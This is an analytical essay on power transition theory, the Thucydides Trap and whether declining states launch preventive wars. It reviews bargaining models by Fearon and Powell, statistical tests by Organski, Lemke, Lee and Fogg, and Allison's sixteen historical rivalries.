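# Power transition theory, the Thucydides Trap and whether declining parties strike first

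## Why a party that expects to weaken might strike first

Power transition theory is a family of ideas in international relations about what happens when one state catches up with another. The political scientist A.F.K. Organski set out the original version in 1958, arguing that major war is most likely near parity, when a rising challenger is roughly as strong as the leading state, and around the time the challenger overtakes it. "The Thucydides Trap" is a newer and more popular name for much the same danger. Graham Allison of Harvard took it from the Greek historian Thucydides, who blamed the Peloponnesian War on the growth of Athenian power and the fear it caused in Sparta.

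Organski expected the challenger to start the fighting. Thucydides' remark suggests that the established power might start it, since Sparta held that position and the Spartans were afraid. A state whose leaders expect it to be weaker in ten years may fight now, while it can still win. This reasoning is sound enough under certain assumptions, which are where most of the later disputes begin. How often leaders act on it is a separate question.

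### Prevention and pre-emption

The political scientist Jack Levy, in *Preventive War*, defines preventive war as a strategy of using military force to forestall an adverse shift in the distribution of power between two states. Leaders who adopt it expect that as their adversary grows stronger, their own bargaining leverage will shrink, the adversary's demands will escalate, and war may come anyway on worse terms. They reason that war is "better now than later". The immediate dispute matters less to them than the shift in power.

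Decline in this sense is relative. Levy pointed out in *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War* (1987) that a state growing in absolute terms can still have a reason to attack a rival that is growing faster. Even a limited gain that leaves the rival weaker can be enough if it takes the rival across a military threshold, most clearly the possession of nuclear weapons.

Pre-emption differs from prevention, though public debate often confuses the two. A pre-emptive attacker would rather have no war at all, but believes the other side is about to attack and wants the advantage of striking first. A preventive attacker wants a war soon because it fears a worse war, or a worse peace, years from now. Levy cites Israel's 1967 strike on Egyptian airfields as pre-emptive and its 1981 bombing of an Iraqi nuclear reactor as preventive.

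Some scholars define preventive war more broadly. Jonathan Renshon includes wars fought to avoid a loss of status or prestige, and the historian Paul Schroeder includes wars fought to rescue an international order that seems about to break down. Levy objects that both extensions put too many different causes under one name.

Levy has written about the preventive motive since the 1980s and thinks it important, but is also uneasy about calling any war "a preventive war", as if that were a type of war. In Levy's view, the label would fit if the preventive motive had been sufficient by itself to cause the war, and "I can think of no empirical case that qualifies." The motive may have been necessary for Israel's attack on Egypt in 1956, for example, but if other things were necessary too, the label misleads. Levy therefore prefers to speak of a preventive *motive*, one cause among several, and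 uses "preventive war" as shorthand for a war in which that motive was the primary cause.

### What makes the motive stronger

The motive does not always lead to war, so Levy lists hypotheses about when it is strongest. Levy admits that the list falls short of a well-developed theory.

A declining state has more reason to strike first when it expects a larger shift in power, because it will have to concede more later. A rival that will overtake it completely is therefore more dangerous than one that will only partly catch up. The state has less reason to strike if it expects the shift to reverse. British leaders in the mid-1930s thought that Germany's gains in strength would be temporary, and Levy regards this belief as the critical factor behind appeasement. A fast rise increases the incentive to strike because it leaves less time to rearm, find allies or reach an accommodation. Leaders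 who cannot tell how far a rival will rise also treat the pace of its rise as a clue.

Having those alternatives weakens the motive to strike first, while expecting hostility strengthens it. An unresolved territorial dispute or a long rivalry makes it more likely that the rising state will use its new strength for war or extortion. Levy illustrates both points with Israel after Czechoslovakia sold arms to Egypt in 1955. Israeli leaders already believed that a "second round" of war was inevitable, and they had failed to obtain arms from France or the United States.

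Whether a declining state strikes first also depends on its chance of winning now with bearable losses. Bismarck compared preventive war to suicide for fear of death, and weak states rarely attack stronger ones whose lead is growing. But an enormous advantage can weaken the motive too, because a state far stronger than a small but growing opponent faces no urgent threat. A limited strike, such as a raid on a weapons plant, may gain too little time to justify the risk if the target could rebuild within a few years.

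Levy adds that the incentive to strike first depends on the number of great powers. When there are many, a declining state can hope to find allies later, and it must worry that a damaging war will expose it to a third state. Both reasons to wait are weaker when there are only two great powers. Domestic politics can also discourage a first strike. The strategist Bernard Brodie doubted that politicians would gamble at unlimited stakes for a speculative gain in the distant future, and an elected leader can leave the consequences of delay to a successor. But Levy also cites psychological evidence that people take larger risks to avoid losses than to make gains, and the leader of a declining state is roughly in the position of trying to avoid losses.

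There are so many conditions, some pushing in opposite directions, that a historian can explain almost any decision after the event. The historian can attribute an attack to a large, rapid shift in power, or restraint to the availability of allies. The list is testable only if someone rates the conditions before looking at what happened.

### Why the parties cannot simply make a deal

It is puzzling that wars happen at all, because war destroys things and both sides could do better by agreeing in advance to a division similar to the one the fighting would produce. Powell, in *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, compares this to an old paradox about labour strikes. A strike costs both the firm and the workers, so it is unclear why they don't sign at the start the contract they will sign at the end.

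James Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), showed that a commitment problem can lead to war even without the more familiar causes, such as the sides disagreeing about who would win or hiding how hard they are willing to fight. A rising party may sincerely offer generous terms for the future, but the declining party can foresee that its rival will be able to demand better ones once it is stronger, and that no court or police force will exist to hold it to its word.

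Contrary to the usual picture, Fearon concludes that the declining party attacks "because it fears the peace it will have to accept" later, even if it doesn't expect to be attacked. Fearon's example is the 1991 war over Kuwait. If Iraq had gone on to conquer Saudi Arabia, it would not have invaded the United States, but it would have controlled enough oil to have great leverage over a country that depended on oil. That prospect was reason enough to fight. The argument doesn't require either side to be wicked or to misjudge the other's character. In the model, both sides understand each other perfectly and would like to avoid the losses war brings.

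Robert Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, put the argument in a general form. Suppose two parties are dividing a stream of benefits, a fresh "pie" in each period. At any time either of them can fight and so lock in some expected share of everything still to come, at the price of destroying part of it. The rising party wants to buy off the declining party and avoid a war today. What is the most it can offer? It can hand over the whole of today's pie. From tomorrow on, however, it will be able to secure a certain amount by fighting, so a promise to accept less than that amount is not believable. The declining party's best possible peace is therefore everything there is to divide, minus what the rising party can guarantee itself later. War follows when fighting now is worth more than that, or, with the terms rearranged, when

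*W* + *δG* > *B*

*W* is what the declining party can expect from war now, and *G* is what the rising party can guarantee itself from the next period on. The discount factor *δ*, a number between 0 and 1, measures how much the parties care about the future, and *B* is the value of everything there is to divide, now and later. Powell also states the condition in words, saying that bargaining breaks down when the shift in power from one period to the next is larger than the bargaining surplus, which is the gap between what there is to divide and what the two sides could secure by fighting today.

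The same mechanism applies beyond relations between states: Powell found it in other scholars' models of coups, long civil wars and politicians' efforts to protect a policy from their successors. It also covers pre-emption, because a party that chooses not to strike first gives that advantage to its opponent, which is itself a sudden shift in power. And it applies to some concessions, when the other side could use what it gains to demand more. In 1939 Finland refused to cede a few small islands to the Soviet Union, partly, in Fearon's reading, because the Finns feared Stalin would use them to press for more.

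### An example with invented numbers

In an example with made-up figures, two parties divide a prize worth 1 this year and another worth 1 next year, and they value both years equally. A war this year would decide who gets both prizes and would destroy 10 percent of their value. The declining party would have a 0.8 probability of winning a war this year, but only 0.2 if it waited until next year.

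If the declining party fights now, it can expect 0.8 × 2 × 0.9, or 1.44. If it waits, the rising party can give it at most this year's whole prize, worth 1. Next year the rising party could expect 0.72 from a war (a 0.8 chance of winning a prize worth 1, less the 10 percent that war destroys), so it will leave the declining party no more than 0.28. The best possible peace is therefore worth 1.28 to the declining party, which is less than the 1.44 it expects from fighting now, so it attacks. In terms of the inequality, 1.44 plus 0.72 is 2.16, which is more than the 2 available.

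The war is still wasteful. It leaves the rising party with an expected 0.36, so the two parties together get 1.80 and the war destroys 0.20. Both would do better under an agreement that gave the declining party 1.5 and the rising party 0.5. But the rising party would have to give up the whole prize this year and then accept 0.5 next year, when it could get 0.72 by fighting. The declining party therefore has no reason to believe a promise to keep the agreement.

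Small changes to these numbers can make peace the better choice. If the declining party's chance of winning falls only to 0.6, the rising party can secure just 0.36 next year, and peace is worth up to 1.64 to the declining party, against the same 1.44 from war. The two options are equal if the chance falls to about 0.38. Peace is also better if the chance still falls to 0.2 but war destroys 20 percent of the prize. Fighting now then yields 1.28, while the best peace yields 1.36, because a more destructive war reduces both what the declining party gains by attacking today and what the rising party can threaten to take tomorrow. With these odds, war is not worth starting if it would destroy more than a sixth of the prize.

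The rising party can also gain by making itself weaker. If it gives up enough of its future strength to leave its rival a 0.4 chance of winning a war next year, the declining party can get up to 1.46 without fighting and no longer wants a war. The rising party then keeps 0.54, compared with 0.36 if its rival attacks. Fearon compares this to the European practice of "compensation", in which a state that gained territory was expected to let others make matching gains.

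Expected hostility is on Levy's list but isn't part of this calculation, because the model assumes that the rising party will use all its leverage. Real leaders may expect it to show restraint. In the original example, waiting is as good as fighting if the declining party is confident of getting 0.44 next year, so it can tolerate a fair amount of pressure from the rising party.

Two of the example's assumptions strongly affect its result, in opposite directions. One is the short horizon, which favours peace. With only two years to share, a party offered the whole of this year's prize is getting a very large part of the total. Powell also works out a version that goes on for ever, with patient parties and a single, lasting shift in power. In that version, if war destroys 10 percent of the prize, a fall of little more than 11 percentage points in the declining party's chance of winning is enough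 to cause war. The fall from 0.8 to 0.6, which did not cause war over two years, would therefore do so.

The other assumption, that a single war settles everything, favours attack. If a war this year decided only this year's prize, the declining party could expect 0.72 from fighting and at most 0.28 next year. That total of 1.00 is well below the 1.28 it could have had in peace. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) object on related grounds that this whole line of theory does not explain how fighting removes the commitment problem unless one side obliterates the other. Most wars end with both sides surviving, and the loser may start to rise again.

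### What a base rate needs

The argument shows that preventive attack can be rational, but not how common the necessary conditions are. Estimating that requires a base rate, the number of strikes divided by the number of occasions on which one could have happened. The literature has much more material on the strikes than on the occasions.

The historian A.J.P. Taylor, whom Fearon quotes, held that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. Even if Taylor was right, his claim concerns the share of wars that were preventive. Predicting whether a declining power will attack requires knowing the share of declines that led to war, so the declines that did not lead to war must be counted too. Levy notes that Britain did not fight the United States when the Americans overtook it at the end of the nineteenth century, and that the United States did not attack the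 Soviet Union or China to keep them from getting nuclear weapons.

Compiling such a list is hard because cases should be chosen by whether leaders *expected* a shift in power. *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* (2015) argues that quantitative tests need a measure of those expectations, and that observed power is a poor substitute. A successful strike stops the shift that provoked it, so the shift never appears in the figures. In Levy's judgement, standard indices of national strength track armies, populations and economies reasonably well but miss sudden jumps, such as the completion of the trans-Siberian railway or the Iraqi nuclear programme. Such jumps have frightened governments into considering an attack. The list may also omit cases where fear of attack persuaded a state never to start arming, which *When do power shifts lead to war* argues can happen when rivals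 can see the investment. Finally, someone must decide whether a twenty-year rivalry counts as one occasion or twenty, a choice that alone can change the rate by a factor of twenty.

Counting the cases in which a declining party struck first requires a rule about who struck and why. Recording who fired first is not enough, because a government bent on preventive war may prefer to provoke its rival into opening hostilities, with an eye to opinion at home and abroad. Levy notes that German leaders in 1914 insisted on letting Russia mobilise before they moved. It is also not always obvious which party was in decline. In *An Economic Theory of War*, Monteiro and Debs (2018) observe that the models of Fearon and Powell predict that rising states will keep the peace, since they gain by waiting, and offer Japan in the Second World War as a rising state that fought anyway. Levy, following Dale Copeland,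 treats Japan's 1941 attack as the act of a state that feared decline, which would make it a leading example of the theory rather than an exception.

It is hard to establish whether a state went to war because it feared decline. When Japan went to war with Russia in 1904, according to Levy, it was alarmed by the Trans-Siberian Railway, the growth of Russia's Far Eastern fleet and the fortification of Port Arthur. Fearon uses the same war to illustrate a different cause, disagreement about who would win. Russian leaders were almost certain of victory and refused to compromise, while the Japanese chief of staff gave Japan an even chance if it attacked at once. Both accounts may well be true, which makes it hard to classify the war under a single cause. Levy warned in 1987 that behaviour alone can't settle such cases. Official explanations can't either, because a government that simply wants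 conquest has good reason to claim that its rival was growing too strong.

Scholars use very different rules for deciding which wars were preventive, as Vasquez (2014) describes in *Was the first world war a preventive war?* Some count a war as preventive if anyone in the attacking state had a preventive motive. Vasquez would count it only if that motive was the primary cause and any others were absent or clearly subordinate. Matthew Kocher, in *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, calls the American invasion of Iraq in 2003 a preventive war without qualification. Levy says more cautiously that American leaders used popular fears of an Iraqi bomb as a primary rationale for it. A workable rule would count a war as preventive if the party that started or deliberately provoked the fighting expected at the time to grow weaker, and if the decision-makers' private papers show that this expectation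 was their main reason. If the rule instead required the motive to be sufficient by itself, Levy's count of preventive wars would be zero.

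## Statistical tests of power transition theory since 1958

Organski argued that peace is safest when one state is much stronger than the others, that war becomes likely as a second state draws level, and that the attacker is usually the weaker of the two. He was writing against the doctrine of the balance of power, which holds that peace lasts while the great powers are roughly equal and breaks down when one of them pulls ahead and uses its advantage.

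Organski and Kugler (1980), in *The War Ledger*, describe the world's states as a pyramid with a dominant nation at the top, once Britain and later the United States, and the great powers just below it. The dominant nation and its supporters have set up an international order and divided the benefits. A state that reaches full strength afterwards had no part in making the rules, and the dominant nation is rarely willing to give it more than a small share of the benefits. If that state has grown fast and expects to keep growing, it has reason to think it can catch the leader, and it won't accept second place when first place would bring so much more. It can do little about its dissatisfaction while it is weak, but near parity it has a real chance of winning.

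In power transition theory, a state's strength comes mainly from its population, the productivity of its economy and the government's ability to draw on both. Alliances matter much less than in balance-of-power thinking. Organski was therefore interested in shifts in power that come from industrialisation and usually take decades.

Organski and Kugler mention the preventive argument on their first pages, as part of a long-held belief about the causes of war. But in their own model the attacker is the dissatisfied challenger, which is the rising party. Even a perfect correlation between parity and war would therefore not show that declining parties strike first, since the challenger might have started every war. The word "weaker" can also mislead, because Organski's attacker is weaker in that it has not yet caught up, whereas a preventive attacker is typically still the stronger side but expects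 to lose its lead soon.

### Five wars in ten overtakings

*The War Ledger* includes an early and much-cited test of the theory. The test covers the great powers from 1860 to 1975, in periods of about twenty years, and measures power by gross national product. For each pair of leading contenders in each period, it records whether the two were roughly equal, whether one was overtaking the other, and whether they fought a major war. Later writers usually quote the finding that major war broke out in five of the ten cases where one contender was overtaking the other, and in none of the ten cases without an overtaking, some of which were at parity.

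War occurred in half of the ten cases, which is a high rate, but the sample is small. If the cases were independent, the usual 95 percent confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 19 to 81 percent. But they are not independent, because each world war set several great powers against one another, so one escalation can supply more than one case. The test supports Organski's claim that overtaking is dangerous, but it doesn't establish how dangerous, and a count of wars can't show which side wanted them.

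In his MIT master's thesis, *Generalizing Power Transitions as a Cause of War* (2009), Erik Fogg cites later studies that found the same link among great powers as far back as the 1600s, among the leading states of particular regions, and with several different measures of power.

### Why a foreseen shift need not lead to war

In 1992 Kim and Morrow objected that the theory does not explain why rivals who can see a state rising for decades would concede nothing until it is strong enough to fight a world war over its accumulated demands. They argued that a rising state should demand changes whenever it expects to gain by doing so, and that the others should grant them as its strength grows, so grievances never build up. They also saw nothing special about the moment of overtaking, since a foreseeable shift should have the same effect on demands whether it takes the rising state to 70, 100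 or 130 percent of its rival's strength.

Their model treats war as a matter of timing. *War and Power*, a set of lecture notes, works through it in a form simple enough to calculate. Power shifts steadily over a period that runs from −1 to 1, with parity at 0, and the two states divide something worth 1 per unit of time. If the declining state fights at time *t*, it fixes its expected share for the rest of the period at what its strength can win then, and it pays a cost *C*. If it gives way, its share slides down along with its strength. A declining state that is neutral about risk will prefer fighting to giving way when

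*γ*(1 − *t*)²/12 > *C*

where *γ*, a number between 0 and 1, is the speed of the shift. The left-hand side shrinks as time passes, because there is less and less left to protect.

At a speed of 0.6, an invented figure, if war costs 0.05, or 2.5 percent of everything the two states have to share over the whole period, the declining state will resist any challenge before parity and submit to any after it. If war costs more than 0.2, or 10 percent of the total, it will never resist. The rising state can also work out the date after which the declining state will submit. It has good reason to wait until then, because it can get what it wants without a fight. It will force the issue earlier only if the present arrangement is bad enough that waiting would mean a large loss. In the model, war therefore requires an impatient rising state to mount a challenge while the declining state is still willing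 to resist.

A faster shift in power makes the declining state willing to resist for longer, while Kim and Morrow calculate that, for typical values, slower growth makes the rising state more willing to fight. These opposite effects may be one reason why findings on the speed of shifts conflict. Fogg finds that faster shifts raise the probability of war, but also cites a 1997 study's conclusion that slow shifts are more dangerous because the two states spend longer near parity.

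The model is less reliable on the effects of the declining state's attitude to risk. Kim and Morrow concluded that a more cautious declining state would hold out for longer, except at extreme values. The lecture notes use a different formula for how the state values its share and get roughly the opposite result. Their author finds no clear reason to prefer either formula.

Kim and Morrow also argue that no state starts a war it expects to be long and bloody, so a shift in power can explain only the small war from which a great war grows. The First World War began with Austria's declaration of war on Serbia, and the Second with a German attack on Poland. Each grew because linked disputes or alliances drew in other powers. If this is right, the five wars in *The War Ledger* partly reflect how easily wars spread, which has little to do with why one state attacks another.

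The argument depends on concessions keeping pace with strength, which in Powell's model they cannot do if the shift is large and sudden. The two results are compatible, because states ought to be able to use bargaining to manage the slow, visible shifts Organski had in mind, but not sudden ones. Monteiro and Debs add that economic growth very rarely causes large, rapid shifts.

### Testing the preventive motive directly

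Organski's followers tested a theory about challengers. In *Investigating the Preventive Motive for War*, Douglas Lemke (2003) tested whether a preventive motive leads declining states to start wars. Lemke noted that this motive was prominent in many arguments about world politics, yet nobody had made a general statistical study of how common it was or how often it led to war. After defining the motive in measurable terms, Lemke found that it was frequently present when wars broke out but had no consistent effect on the probability of war.

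Those two findings are consistent. Relative power is always shifting, so some state is almost always losing ground to a rival, and a motive for war that common is of little use for predicting war. If Lemke measured the motive correctly, the findings are strong evidence against the idea that relative decline usually leads to attack.

The measurement is open to doubt, though. To get closer to what leaders expect, Bell and Johnson, in *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War*, built a statistical model that forecasts each state's future power. Their results supported the preventive argument. When a state's expected future chance of winning a war rose, its opponent was more likely to start a war against it.

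Of these tests, this one comes closest to testing whether declining parties strike first, because it specifies both the expectation and the side that attacks. However, its result shows only the direction of the effect. War between any two states in a given year is so rare that its probability could double and still be tiny. A forecast made from published data is also only a stand-in for what leaders believed, since it can't include a secret weapons programme or a general's private belief that the army will stay strong for only three more years.

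*Preventive war and sovereign debt (2022)* extends Lemke's data on pairs of major powers between 1816 and 1992 to test how the interest a government pays on its debt affects the chance of preventive war. It found that higher interest made war more likely, even though it also makes war more expensive, which should discourage it. The paper's model also implies that the most dangerous shifts in power are extreme but fairly unlikely to happen. A measure of average decline would hardly register such a shift.

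### What an index of national power leaves out

Most of these studies measure power with the Composite Index of National Capabilities from the Correlates of War project, a long-running effort to collect data on wars. The index averages a state's share of the world total in six quantities: total population, urban population, iron and steel production, energy, military personnel and military spending.

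None of the six components captures a sudden jump such as a first nuclear weapon, and their average can stay almost level while the one that frightens a neighbour doubles. For studies like Lemke's, Levy recommends separate military, economic and demographic indicators, because governments fear particular capabilities. In the mid-1930s the French most feared the growth of the German army, while the British worried about German air power. In 1914 the German government was concerned about the forces Russia would have ready by 1917.

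The index can also overstate a state's strength. Fogg used it to look for wars fought near parity but missed the 1962 war between China and India, because China's huge population and output of poor-quality iron made China look far stronger than it was on a Himalayan frontier. Fogg's search also missed the Russo-Japanese War, partly because the index counted Russia's whole army, when Japan had to face only the forces Russia could bring to the Far East.

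Errors of this kind usually pull an estimated effect towards zero. If some states recorded as declining felt secure, and some recorded as secure were terrified, a real tendency to attack will be spread across both groups, and the difference between them may disappear. Lemke's null result is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, at least for sudden shifts. It is better evidence about slow economic decline, which the index measures reasonably well. But if Kim and Morrow are right, slow decline should have little effect anyway.

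Another problem is that Fogg measures a shift by how much the gap between two states changed over the previous five years, while leaders considering a preventive attack are looking at the next five. Past and future shifts are often similar because growth tends to continue. They differ when a government learns that its rival has just bought weapons or begun an army reform, and in those cases the incentive to strike at once is greatest.

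### Which side begins

Fogg summarises a later defence of the theory in which Lemke conceded that the rising state does not always start the war but held that it usually provokes it. In *When Are Power Shifts Dangerous?* (2006), Dong Sun Lee objects that a rising state does better to wait, which is consistent with the bargaining models.

Lee collected twelve shifts in power between great powers from 1860 to 1945. In each, one side's gross domestic product changed by at least 20 percent relative to the other's over roughly a decade. Lee avoided a common fault in this literature, which is picking cases because they ended in war. The table sorts the shifts by whether the two sides reached parity or one overtook the other.

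| Lee's twelve power shifts, 1860–1945 | Declining state started a war | Rising state started a war | No war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity or overtaking | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Neither | 4 | 2 | 0 |

Declining states started wars in six of twelve power shifts, and rising states in four. Organski's prediction fits these cases poorly, because all six shifts without parity or overtaking ended in war, and the rising state attacked in only two of the six with parity or overtaking.

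Lee included only pairs in which the declining state's military planners already regarded the rising state as their main enemy in the region, so six out of twelve is not the rate at which declining states in general attack. The sample omits declines that alarmed nobody, and there must have been many. The ten cases of war come from only four conflicts: the Franco-Prussian War, the Russo-Japanese War and the two world wars. Four of the ten come from the First World War, in which Germany counts both as a declining state attacking Russia and as a rising state attacking France and Britain. All three descriptions are fair, but they refer to decisions that one government took within a few days.

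Lee's own explanation is that a declining state attacks when it has a plan for a quick victory by manoeuvre, such as outflanking the enemy, and mostly holds back when it can expect only a war of attrition. All five declining states with such a plan attacked, and only one of the seven without one did. This fits Levy's point that the motive must be combined with a good chance of winning without heavy losses. Lee rejects the objection that governments bent on war will find a plan, arguing that if planning were so easy, no army would ever have gone to war with a plan for attrition, and many have.

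Regime type fits the same cases equally well. *Domestic Structure and Preventive War (1992)* states that declining authoritarian leaders have preferred preventive war, while no democracy has ever started one. Levy thinks "never" is too strong but accepts that democracies may be more constrained. In five of the cases on Lee's list, the declining state was a democracy (Britain three times and France twice), and it never attacked. In the other seven, the declining state was undemocratic, if Napoleon III's France is counted as such, and it attacked in all but one (Russia facing Germany in the 1870s and 1880s). Twelve cases are too few to separate the effect of regime type from that of a war plan.

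Fogg went to the other extreme, with more than 570,000 observations, each of them one pair of states in one year between 1821 and 2001. There were 616 wars, or 0.11 percent of the total. Among pairs that were both close to parity and highly "relevant" to each other, meaning powerful and near, the rate was much higher:

| Fogg's data, 1821–2001 | Pair-years | Wars | Wars as a share of pair-years | Wars started by the revisionist state |
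|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10 percent for parity and relevance | 4,564 | 146 | 3.2% | 49% |
| Top 5 percent for parity and relevance | 1,152 | 51 | 4.4% | 53% |

The last column suggests that knowing which state wanted to change the existing order predicts who started the war about as well as a coin toss. This weakens Organski's account of the challenger. It gives less support to the opposite view, that declining states strike first, because the state that wants change is not always the one that is rising, and two states can stay equal in power for years.

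The other figures also need care, because Fogg counts any use of force as a war, including clashes with few deaths. Much of the raised risk also comes from relevance alone. Among the 1 percent of pair-years with the highest relevance, whatever the balance of power, the rate of war was about 5 percent, so large neighbours fight fairly often whether or not they are equal.

If a pair of states ran a 3.2 percent risk of war every year for twenty years, and each year were independent, the chance of at least one war would be 48 percent, close to the five in ten in *The War Ledger*. The match is partly luck, because the two studies define war very differently.

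Researchers who agree on the events of a war can also disagree about who started it. In September 1939 Germany invaded Poland, and Britain then declared war on Germany. Lee records this as a war started by the rising state, while Fogg offers it as an example of one started by the state defending the existing order. With samples this small, a few such decisions can reverse the finding about which side usually strikes first.

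### Do overtakings cause wars, or wars overtakings?

In *Lost in transition*, Lebow and Valentino (2009) make the broadest attack on the theory. They argue that the pyramid hardly ever existed, since no state has for long ordered the international system to suit itself at the expense of the other major powers. They find that power transitions are very rare, that different rates of economic growth seldom cause them, and that most have been peaceful. Wars between rising and dominant powers are infrequent, and neither side has fought them mainly to defend or revise the international order. The finding hardest to reconcile with Organski's theory is that transitions more often result from wars than cause them.

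If this last claim is right and states often change places because one of them has lost a war, overtaking and war will appear together in the data even if fear of overtaking never led any state to fight. This possibility casts doubt on every correlation in the field. It is a particular problem for studies that divide history into twenty-year periods, because they may not distinguish a war that came before an overtaking from one that came after it in the same period.

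One answer from power transition scholars is that peaceful transitions are consistent with the theory, because it predicts war only when the rising state is dissatisfied. Their usual example of a satisfied rising state is the United States, which overtook Britain peacefully. This answer is sound if researchers can measure dissatisfaction without looking at whether a war followed, which they have found hard. Lemke proposed measuring dissatisfaction by the pace of a state's military build-up. But states also build up their forces when they fear attack, so the measure may reflect fear of war as well as dissatisfaction.

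Another answer is that Lebow and Valentino look for the hierarchy on too large a scale. Lemke and others have argued that each region has its own hierarchy, with a leader and challengers. This gives them many more cases to test, including wars unrelated to world leadership, such as the Iran-Iraq War, but it also moves the theory some way from Organski's original subject.

They can cite *The War Ledger* itself on reverse causation. Organski and Kugler followed countries after major wars and found that the losers made up their losses in less than two decades, by which time all the combatants were about where they would have been without the war. If so, defeat can't explain lasting changes in rank, although it could still explain a temporary overtaking just after a war. The finding would also weaken the case for preventive war, since defeating a rising rival would hold it back for perhaps fifteen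 or twenty years.

If most power transitions are peaceful, declining powers must usually let their rivals rise, and two papers offer explanations. Duan's *Power transition in process* (2025) argues that a dominant power finds it hard to tell which state will become its challenger, partly because a rising state may accommodate it early on to avoid hostility. Philipp Fuerst's *On the Strategic Implications of Power Shifts* (2010) gives the rising state an even more active role. A state that could become the target of a preventive attack has good reason to prevent one, by limiting its own gains or by making promises that it would suffer for breaking.

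Fuerst supports this with three case studies. Between 1949 and 1955, West Germany reassured France through the European Coal and Steel Community and then through limits on its rearmament within a Western alliance. France accepted a limited German army. In the 1930s, Germany saw that France was unwilling to fight, so it took what it wanted without needing to reassure anyone. Between 1952 and 1956, Egypt neither reassured Israel nor coerced it, which Fuerst says was mainly because Egyptian domestic politics made reassurance unattractive. Israel attacked in October 1956.

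## Allison's sixteen rivalries and the objections to them

Early in his history of the Peloponnesian War, Thucydides names what he considers the war's truest cause, though people mentioned it least at the time. In Allison's wording, the rise of Athens and the fear it caused in Sparta "made war inevitable", a phrase that goes back to Richard Crawley's Victorian translation. The Greek verb is less absolute. It means "to compel", and a more literal translation would be that the Athenians, by growing great and frightening the Spartans, compelled them to go to war. Fear can compel people and still leave them a choice, and Thucydides describes a debate at Sparta in which Archidamus, one of its two kings, argued for delay and lost.

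In Bowdoin College's *Avoiding the Drift to War* (2018), the political scientist Seth Jaffe reads Thucydides's whole history as advice to future leaders to know themselves and show restraint. Allison has called "inevitable" an exaggeration for emphasis. His own list rules out a literal reading of the word, since four of its sixteen rivalries ended peacefully.

Sparta's side struck first. In 432 BC the Spartan assembly voted that Athens had broken the treaty between them, and Thucydides says that fear of Athens' growing power moved the voters more than their allies' complaints did. Sparta refused Athens' offer of arbitration. In the spring of 431 Thebes, an ally of Sparta, attacked Plataea, an ally of Athens, and about eighty days later the Spartan king Archidamus invaded Athenian territory. Athens had provoked the other side by supporting Corcyra against Corinth, one of Sparta's main allies,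 shutting Megara's traders out of its harbours, and besieging Potidaea, a Corinthian colony.

The Peloponnesian War is a fair example of a preventive attack, but perhaps not of one power slowly overtaking another. Oxford Analytica's *IR theorists misrepresent Thucydides* points out that Athens was not a new power in 431 BC, since it had already fought a war with Sparta from 460 to 446. On this account, Sparta feared encirclement after Corcyra, which had a large navy, allied with Athens. The historian Donald Kagan argued that Athens' power had not grown in the decade after the peace of 446. If both are right, Sparta feared a sudden gain in Athenian power through an alliance, which is the kind of shift that is most dangerous in Powell's model.

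### From a novelist's talk to a summit in Washington

The novelist Herman Wouk coined the phrase "Thucydides Trap" in a talk at the US Naval War College on 16 April 1980, according to CounterPunch's *The Thucydides Trap According to Thucydes* (2026). That autumn, the college's journal published his essay on modern warfare, *Sadness and Hope* (1980). Allison revived the phrase and applied it to China in a newspaper column in 2012, a long article in *The Atlantic* in 2015 and the book *Destined for War* in 2017.

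Chinese leaders took up the term. In Seattle in 2015, Xi Jinping said that no such trap existed, but that great powers could make one for themselves by repeated miscalculation. When he received Donald Trump in Beijing on 14 May 2026, Xi asked whether the two countries could "overcome the Thucydides Trap" (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump*, 2026). In Washington that September, he answered that it "can be overcome". Wang (2026) suggests in *How US and China can nimbly escape the Thucydides Trap* that this may have been the most consequential sentence of the visit. Xi also set out terms for avoiding military conflict at his White House meeting with Trump (The Irish Times, *China's Xi tells Trump*, 2026).

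The phrase "Thucydides Trap" is useful to a Chinese president because, as CounterPunch remarks, it puts China and the United States on the same level. Its use is little evidence of whether either government expects a war.

### How Allison built the list

Allison's project at Harvard's Belfer Center sought every case since 1500 in which a rising power threatened to displace a major ruling power. The project's *Resources and Methodology* explains that the researchers relied on historians to identify the cases, starting with general histories, comparing these with leading accounts of each rivalry, and using *The New Cambridge Modern History* to settle disagreements. A ruling power may dominate a region, such as western Europe, or a domain, such as the sea. A rivalry ends in "war" if fighting between the two sides kills at least 1,000 people in a year.

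The table shows the sixteen cases in the Belfer Center's *Thucydides's Trap Case File*. The last column, added to Allison's data, shows which side first attacked or declared war. It mostly follows the Case File's narratives.

| Ruling power | Rising power | Period | Outcome | Who moved first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portugal | Spain | Late 15th century | No war | |
| France | Hapsburgs | 16th century | War | France, through allies (1521) |
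| Hapsburgs | Ottoman Empire | 16th–17th centuries | War | Ottoman Empire (1526) |
| Hapsburgs | Sweden | 17th century | War | Sweden (1630) |
| Dutch Republic | England | 17th century | War | England (1652) |
| France | Britain | 17th–18th centuries | War | France, in the Rhineland (1688) |
| Britain | France | 1792–1815 | War | France (1793), Britain (1803) |
| Britain and France | Russia | 1850s | War | Britain and France (1854) |
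| France | Germany | 1870–71 | War | France |
| China and Russia | Japan | 1894–1905 | War | Japan (1894 and 1904) |
| Britain | United States | Early 20th century | No war | |
| Britain, with France and Russia | Germany | 1914–18 | War | Germany |
| Soviet Union, France and Britain | Germany | 1939–45 | War | Germany |
| United States | Japan | 1941–45 | War | Japan |
| United States | Soviet Union | 1940s–1980s | No war | |
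| Britain and France | Germany | Since the 1990s | No war | |

Allison counts twelve wars in sixteen rivalries, which gives the well-known figure of 75 percent. MacDougall (2017), in a review of Allison's book *Destined for War*, notes that Allison's early articles counted 11 wars in 15 cases, and that one peaceful case replaced another between the 2015 and 2017 lists. Allison dropped Japan's rise against the Soviet Union in the 1970s and 1980s and added Spain's rise against Portugal. The new case fits the selection rule poorly, because the search was supposed to begin in 1500 and Spain and Portugal settled their dispute by treaty in 1494.

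### Which rivalries belong on the list

Allison answers the charge of picking convenient cases by saying that the project sought "the entire universe of cases" rather than a sample. Selection bias can't arise when a researcher has every case, so this is a good answer if the list is complete. But the project's website also named 14 further candidates for a second phase, and MacDougall counted seven wars and seven peaceful outcomes among them. Adding all 14 would bring the total to 19 wars in 30 cases, or 63 percent.

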